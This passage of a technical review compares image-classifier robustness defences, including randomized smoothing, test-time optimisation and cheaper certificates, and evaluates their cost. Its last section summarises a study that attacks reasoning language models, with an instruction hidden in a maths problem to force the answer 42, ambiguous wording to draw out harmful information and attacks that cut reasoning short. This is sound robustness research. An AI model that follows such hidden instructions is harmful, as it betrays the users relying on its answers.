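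Nemcovsky and colleagues also seem to have swapped the names of the two averaged attacks. In their formulas, the attack they call SmoothAdv averages the logits before converting them to probabilities. The one they present as new averages the probabilities, as the original SmoothAdv does. Their finding that "SmoothAdv" was the weaker attack is therefore not evidence against the original.

They acknowledge that injecting noise has an effect similar to hiding the gradient. In their favour, adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained network left accuracy at 58% to 60%, so this test showed no obvious failure of the direct attack. But such transfer is often weak, and the evaluation did not include AutoAttack.

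A black-box attack shows more clearly what the extra passes add. Under this attack, an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-20 had 33.1% accuracy. A network with noisy weights had 48.8% with one pass, 51.0% with a vote over 4 passes and 51.6% with a vote over 8, so a single pass gave most of the improvement. On a Wide-ResNet-34, accuracy fell slightly, from 56.3% with one pass to 55.1% with four.

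### Defences that optimise at test time

Some defences use their extra computation to run an optimisation on each incoming image, rather than to repeat the same calculation with new noise. The optimisation either cleans the image or adjusts the network before it classifies the image. Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine such defences on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the accuracy of the underlying network alone, which they call the static model. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, except for the defence that corrects internal activations, where it is 2/255.

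| What the defence does | Inference time | Reported (%) | Re-measured (%) | Static model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer based on a differential equation (SODEF) | 2× | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Corrects the network's internal activations | 59× | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Changes the image to increase the loss summed over all classes | 46× | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Changes the image to make the network more confident in its answer | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
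| Changes the image until two altered versions give similar outputs | 518× | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Cleans the image in one gradient step | 4× | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Changes the image until a detector judges it clean | 40× | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Changes the image to restore its natural structure | 407× | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Adds noise, cleans ten copies and averages the results | 176× | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

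Every defence was less robust than its designers had reported. Croce and colleagues conclude that none significantly improved on static defences. Five of the nine used a network that was already robust. Four of those five became weaker, by 1.0 to 5.5 points, and the fifth did not improve. Three of the drops are 2 points or less, so another set of test images might reverse them, but there is no sign of a gain to justify up to 407 times the inference time.

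The failures had different causes. The defence that increases the network's confidence cannot change the predicted class, so it does not move the decision boundary. It only flattens the loss, which makes gradients less useful to an attacker. The slowest defence relies on an optimisation that is hard to differentiate through. Croce and colleagues defeated it by averaging the gradients at the intermediate images it produces, so that the attack pushed all of those images towards a wrong class.

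The last defence in the table is the closest to denoised smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to ten copies of the image, denoises each copy in up to ten steps and averages the classifier's probabilities. One prediction takes 10 passes through the classifier and 200 through the denoiser.

The defence's designers tested it with attacks that used the identity function in place of the denoiser's gradient. Croce and colleagues used the full gradient, averaged over 200 noise draws at each of 10 steps, and accuracy fell from the reported 69.7% to 33.7%. That is well above the undefended network's 0%, but one of the robust static models in the same study reached 63.0% with a single pass at the same budget.

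Smoothing is a different kind of defence, and Croce and colleagues excluded methods that only add randomness. A certificate is possible because a smoothed classifier applies the same fixed function to many noisy copies of an image, rather than optimising anything when it receives one. None of the nine defences has a comparable lower bound.

The study therefore shows why a defence that uses extra computation should have to outperform a robust model that doesn't need it, but it does not show that smoothing fails.

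### The matched-cost test

Most papers compare a smoothed classifier with its own undefended network or with other smoothed classifiers. Neither comparison shows whether the defender could have used the same computation better. A test of this would compare smoothing with other defences that use the same amount of computation.

1. Measure how long the vote takes per image on stated hardware, including the denoiser.
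2. Allow a single-pass rival the same time. The rival could be a larger network, an adversarially trained one, or both.
3. Attack and score both systems as in any other fair comparison.
4. Report how much computation the attacker used.

The test should also include a clean pass through the denoised base classifier. This takes much less compute than the vote, so if it were equally robust, the vote would add only the certificate. The report should also include training compute, because off-the-shelf denoised smoothing avoids adversarial training.

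A defence can be useful even when adversarial examples exist, if finding them takes too much compute. A SmoothAdv attack with m = 128 takes 128 times as much compute as the same number of steps against a single-pass model.

With a vote of 100, the defender also needs 100 times as much compute per image, so both sides' compute rises by a similar factor. Raising the vote to 10,000 increases the defender's compute another 100-fold but leaves the attacker's gradient compute unchanged, because m does not depend on N. The defender needs the extra compute for every image the system receives, while the attacker needs it only for the images they attack.

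#### Possible baselines

AdvXL, a 2024 project that scaled up adversarial training, is a strong ImageNet baseline. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that AdvXL's best model has about a billion parameters and was trained on about 5 billion examples. It classifies 83.9% of ImageNet images correctly without an attack and 71% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

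The diffusion denoiser and classifier of Carlini and colleagues together have about 860 million parameters. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to compute, but the compute for one pass through AdvXL is probably closer to that of one noisy pass than to that of a vote over 100 noisy passes.

AdvXL's 71% is not comparable with the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. AdvXL's figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas the certified figure is a lower bound, and the two are for different norms.

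Some published results come closer to a matched-cost test, although none of them equalises the cost.

| Threat | Many passes | One pass | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, 10 steps of PGD | 56.8%: vote of 64, Nemcovsky and colleagues | 57.3%: MART, same type of network | The vote costs 64 times as much |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, versions of Auto-PGD | 33.7%: noise, cleaning and averaging, Croce and colleagues | 63.0%: robust static model, same study | Only the second uses adversarial training |
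| ImageNet, certified at ℓ2 0.14 | 56.1%: 2,000 passes, ResNet-50, Zargarbashi and colleagues | 41.2%: LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | Different networks and unmatched costs |

In the first two rows, the single-pass model does at least as well with much less computation. In the third, where both figures are certified, smoothing does better by 15 points. This suggests that many passes are easier to justify when the defender needs a proof than when the aim is accuracy under known attacks. None of the rows includes a one-step diffusion denoiser, so they don't settle whether the extra passes make denoised smoothing more robust.

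### Cheaper certificates

Recent work reduces the computation needed for certification in three ways. One method stops sampling early and keeps the original guarantee, another provides a weaker guarantee, and a third replaces most of the sampling with an approximation.

#### Stopping early

The standard procedure takes the same number of passes for every image, even if the result is obvious after a few dozen. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes a procedure that stops as soon as the sample shows whether an image is certifiable at a chosen radius.

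At σ = 1, an image has a radius of 0.5 if the base model predicts the right class on more than about 69% of noisy passes. A defender can't repeat the usual test after every pass until it succeeds, because each attempt adds another chance of error. Voráček instead calculates intervals that are all correct at once with the required confidence, however long sampling continues.

One version uses a series of bets to test whether the share could be as low as 69%. A hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each noisy pass, at odds that would be fair if the share were exactly 69%. If the odds are fair, the gambler has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000 units. If the gambler reaches 1,000, the defender can therefore reject 69% with the usual failure rate of 0.1%.

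An image on which the right class wins 99% of passes might take a few dozen passes, while one on which it wins 70% could take tens of thousands. On CIFAR-10, the betting method took an average of 531 passes to decide whether an image was certifiable at radius 0.5. An earlier adaptive method took 1,976, and the usual fixed number is 100,000. At radius 2.0, the betting method averaged 2,130 passes and the earlier adaptive method 4,623.

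This saving does not weaken the guarantee, but the defender has to choose a radius in advance. The procedure only checks whether the image can be certified at that radius and does not find the largest such radius.

#### Accepting a guarantee on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with ProxC, a check that takes much less compute. ProxC adds noise to the image once, runs the classifier, and approves the prediction if the classifier's score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images and measure how often ProxC would approve predictions that the certificate rejects.

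This reduces certification from 1,950 passes to one. The system still uses 50 passes to choose the class, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51. On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, a noise-trained ResNet-50 had 48.5% certified accuracy with the one-pass check and 56.1% with the full certificate.

Certified accuracy drops more at larger radii. For a diffusion denoiser followed by a vision transformer, the design closest to that of Carlini and colleagues, it fell from 55.2% to 47.0% at a radius of 0.25, and from 51.6% to 34.0% at 0.5.

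"Certified" also has a weaker meaning for ProxC. An ordinary certificate covers one particular image, with a small chance of sampling error. ProxC guarantees that, on average, the system will approve an answer changed by an attacker on at most 5% of future images. In the ResNet-50 test it approved about 56% of images, so the guarantee would allow nearly 9% of the approved answers to have been changed by an attacker. The measured rate was lower, at 2.3% of all images, or about 4% of those approved.

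The rate can exceed 5% within a particular class, and the guarantee fails if the system starts receiving a different kind of image. These limits may be acceptable for monitoring a large stream of images, but not for a decision where one error is serious. A defender can also run the full certificate whenever the shorter check rejects an image. At radius 0.14 this took 829 passes on average, about 2.4 times fewer than running the full certificate on every image.

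#### Approximating the noise

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports reducing certification time from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image, and from 691 to 1.4 seconds on a Raspberry Pi with a small CIFAR-10 network. The method runs the network once and uses its derivatives to estimate how noise would affect the class scores. It then samples from a simple distribution fitted to that estimate, which is much faster than running the network again.

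The new method appears to certify the approximation, not the smoothed classifier. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and a network trained without noise, ordinary smoothing certified 8.4% of images at radius 0, using 100,000 passes. With so many passes, that figure should be close to the true share of images on which the right class wins more than half the vote. The new method certified 85.4%, so most of its certificates cannot be correct for that vote.

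The likely cause is the assumption that the network's features change linearly over the range of the noise. Lin and colleagues derive the approximation for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28. Their confidence bound covers the error from sampling the fitted distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour. The method is therefore reported to be faster, but it does not produce the certificate of Cohen and colleagues.

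### Inference compute in language models

Zaremba and colleagues tested whether language models become more robust when they use more computation to answer. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI models that reason through a problem before they answer. They varied the amount of reasoning and the strength of the attack, without training the models to resist those attacks.

In many tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. In one test, the attacker hid an instruction in a maths problem to make the model answer 42. More reasoning helped less reliably when the rules were ambiguous, as with some requests for harmful information, because attackers could find wording that did not clearly break the rules. Another attack tested was designed to make the model reason less, which removes the extra computation that is supposed to protect it.

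A reasoning model uses its computation to work on the problem in steps, each of which can build on earlier ones. A smoothed classifier instead repeats one calculation on noisy copies of the input and takes a vote, and its designer has to choose noise that suits the expected type of change. The reasoning model's gains are not evidence that a larger vote over an image classifier would help, and they come without a certified radius.
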